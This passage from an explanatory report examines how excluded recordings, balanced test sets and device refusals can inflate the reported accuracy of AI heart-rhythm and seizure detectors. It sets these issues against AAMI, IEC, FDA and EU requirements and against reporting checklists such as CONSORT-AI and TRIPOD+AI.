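Pooling can also hide patients for whom the software fails. AAMI mostly asks for gross statistics, which weight every beat equally. Suppose software detects 855 of one patient's 900 early beats and 2 of another's 10. The gross sensitivity is 94.2%, but the average of the two patients' sensitivities is 57.5%. AAMI prefers the gross figure because a few errors in a patient with few early beats can greatly change the average. It also requires results for each recording, so a reader of the full report would see the second patient's low sensitivity.

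AAMI has revised the test since 1998. It published the current edition in 2012 and reaffirmed it in 2020. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes safety standards for electrical equipment, adopted the same databases and exclusions almost word for word in *Medical electrical equipment* (2012), known as IEC 60601-2-47. This standard covers Holter monitors and similar recorders, and unlike EC57 it sets minimum performance requirements for some functions.

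The IEC standard does not apply to devices that record only intermittently, so it seems to exclude smartwatches that take a short tracing when the wearer touches them, although inconclusive tracings are a particular problem for these watches. Both standards also require evidence that software tested on a computer will perform similarly in the actual device. Performance may differ if, for example, a central monitor has less computing power for each patient because it serves several at once.

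### What the FDA asks of test data

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit when a device uses AI. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, and FDA guidance is not binding even when final. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that the agency had made finishing the draft a top priority for the following 12 months.

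The FDA accepts that developers may need to clean their training data, but for test data it recommends only processing that represents what the model will encounter in use. It also recommends that developers justify every exclusion by showing that it matches a step in the finished device. This guidance is close to the deployability test for preparation steps.

This rule is harder to apply to a balanced test set. A strict reading would forbid one, because no device could discard most of the non-seizure clips, but developers studying a rare disease often have to collect extra cases. The FDA asks developers to describe the mix of positive and negative cases and explain how the data represent the intended patients. If the non-cases are a random sample, a reviewer can recalculate precision at the true prevalence.

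Under the draft, test data should also generally come from sites that did not contribute to development, and the FDA suggests that at least three geographically varied US sites may be appropriate. Developers should report whether patients were resting, standing or walking, so testing a classifier only on seated volunteers would leave an obvious gap in its submission. They should also report which equipment recorded the data and give separate results for different sites and types of equipment.

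The FDA also warns about shortcuts. It gives the example of a dataset in which one instrument recorded all the diseased cases, and says the problem is hard to detect if the test data have the same flaw. The Bonn EEG clips have this kind of flaw because they mix electrode types.

### Refused recordings can reverse a comparison

In an appendix, the FDA describes two hypothetical phone-camera devices for detecting skin disease. Both use the same diagnostic model, but device A rejects more images as low quality than device B. Device A will probably look more accurate, because some of the images it rejects are good-quality images of difficult cases.

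The FDA gives no figures, but a hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 1,000 people have the disease, and 800 are easy to diagnose and 200 are hard. Devices A and B use the same model, which detects 95% of the easy cases and 40% of the hard ones. Device A rejects 150 of the hard cases and device B rejects 30.

| | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with an answer | 850 | 970 |
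| Cases detected | 780 | 828 |
| Sensitivity among cases with an answer | 91.8% | 85.4% |
| Sensitivity if refusals count as missed | 78.0% | 82.8% |

Device A looks better by 6.4 percentage points on the recordings it accepts, but it finds 48 fewer people with the disease. The FDA recommends reporting the share of refused cases and repeating the analysis as if the model had failed on all of them. This second analysis gives the lower limit derived earlier for discarded recordings. Reviewers following this guidance would probably question Mao and colleagues' ECG gate, which refused atrial fibrillation far more often than normal rhythms.

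Clinicians who buy the device may learn less about excluded data than the FDA reviewer does. The FDA asks manufacturers to account fully for all enrolled patients in the submission. The test-data details it lists for the device's label include the sites, the sample size and how experts established the correct diagnoses, but the list does not specifically mention the number of excluded recordings.

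### After the device is on sale

The FDA notes that the systems supplying a device's input can change over time without users noticing. The kidney-scan model that failed when the image format changed is an example, although its developers found the fault before clinical use. If safe use depends on hospitals monitoring performance, the manufacturer should explain how in the label.

El-Medany and colleagues point out that a successful test on an independent device does not guarantee the same performance after a firmware update. The FDA asks manufacturers to report any difference between the version they tested and the one they release. Under the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can describe planned changes in its original application and, if the FDA authorises the plan, make them without applying again.

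The FDA is still working out how to evaluate devices that use generative AI before sale and monitor them afterwards, and in August 2026 it issued a discussion paper asking for comments (FDA, 2026). Any resulting rules might apply to systems like DeepArrhythmia, which classifies heartbeats with a language model.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires clinical evidence that a device works under its normal conditions of use, and manufacturers must keep collecting data after sale. These duties apply to all medical devices, and the regulation does not specify which recordings a developer may remove from a test set. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is more specific about data and requires test data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. A developer could take "free of errors" as a reason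 to delete noisy recordings, but this would make the data less complete and less representative of ordinary use.

### Would a benchmark score be enough?

A score on a public dataset has no regulatory weight of its own. The FDA allows manufacturers to use existing databases but asks them to explain why a particular one is appropriate. The table applies some of the FDA's questions to three tests from earlier sections.

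| Question | Bonn clips, random split | MIT-BIH under EC57 | Danish seizure challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the test process data as the device would? | No, experts chose the clips | Mostly, though extra filters are allowed if disclosed | Yes, the conversion was automatic |
| Are the test patients new to the model? | No | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Do they represent the intended patients? | No, there are only ten people and the electrodes differ | Partly, since 25 of 48 recordings were chosen for rare arrhythmias | Partly, since all had seizures and attended one centre |
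| Do refusals or silence count against the system? | Excluded clips do not count | Yes | Yes |

The Danish challenge comes closest to the evidence in the FDA's draft, but it would still need more hospitals and some seizure-free patients to resemble it. Its best F1 score was 32%. An EC57 result is more useful for comparing devices on the same recordings than for estimating how one will perform in a particular clinic.

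Published papers usually contain weaker evidence. El-Medany and colleagues found that most studies of AI for wearable ECGs used existing recordings, and few tested whether patients benefited. They cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Xie and colleagues that reported an AUROC of 1.00 for deep-learning detectors of atrial fibrillation. Many of the pooled studies used public or controlled datasets, and El-Medany and colleagues warn that the figure may overstate performance on recordings that wearers take themselves.

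### Which recordings one product's figures leave out

Vrdoljak and Racz's test of SmartGuard, a wrist-worn ECG device, shows how exclusions can affect a product's published accuracy. One of them works for the Hungarian company behind the device. They compared it with a clinical ECG machine in healthy volunteers who sat still, and found negligible average differences in heart rate and QT interval.

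The software rejects recordings with fewer than two detected heartbeats. It also drops beats whose QRS complex has an implausible width and beats whose measurements lie far from the recording's median, so the published figures cover only the remaining recordings and beats. Because the developers fixed these steps before the final analysis and the software applies them automatically, the FDA's draft would probably allow them, provided that the finished product uses the same steps and the company reports how much data they remove.

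The choice of volunteers may matter more than the filters. Early beats from the lower chambers are usually wide, so the filters might remove the beats a doctor most needs to see in a patient who has many of them. Healthy volunteers have few such beats, so testing on them cannot reveal the problem. Vrdoljak and Racz say their results do not extend to people who have arrhythmias or are exercising. They also found that QT errors in single recordings varied too much for doctors to rely on the device's QT interval for an individual patient.

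Vrdoljak and Racz keep the exact filter settings in confidential technical documents. A regulator could ask to see them, but readers of the paper cannot reproduce the exclusions exactly.

### What reporting guidelines add

Reporting guidelines are checklists of what authors should disclose. The FDA refers developers to three of them: SPIRIT-AI for trial plans, CONSORT-AI for trial results and DECIDE-AI for the first small studies in live care. Under CONSORT-AI, authors should state the inclusion and exclusion criteria for both patients and input data, and explain how they handled poor-quality input. Under DECIDE-AI, they should report the preprocessing steps and how they handled missing or low-quality data.

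Other checklists cover studies of accuracy on existing data, which produce most benchmark scores. Under TRIPOD+AI, the checklist for prediction models, authors should describe preprocessing and quality checks and say whether these were similar across social and demographic groups. STARD, the diagnostic accuracy checklist that STARD-AI extends, includes an item on how authors handled inconclusive results. PROBAST, which PROBAST+AI updates, is a tool for judging studies and includes a question on whether participant exclusions were appropriate.

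Except for PROBAST, these checklists concern disclosure. Researchers who discard the noisiest third of their clips can comply by reporting it, but the score will be just as inflated. Disclosure still helps, because a reader who knows what share of true cases was discarded can calculate the limits on sensitivity.

Many authors skip even basic safeguards, such as testing on new patients or reporting confidence intervals. Silva and colleagues and Berger and colleagues counted these omissions, but they assessed good practice in general, not compliance with any one checklist. Their counts suggest that readers would benefit from the checklists only if journals enforced them. Reviewers could start by asking for one table showing how many patients and recordings the authors began with, how many they removed at each step, and how many of the removed recordings came from people with the disease.
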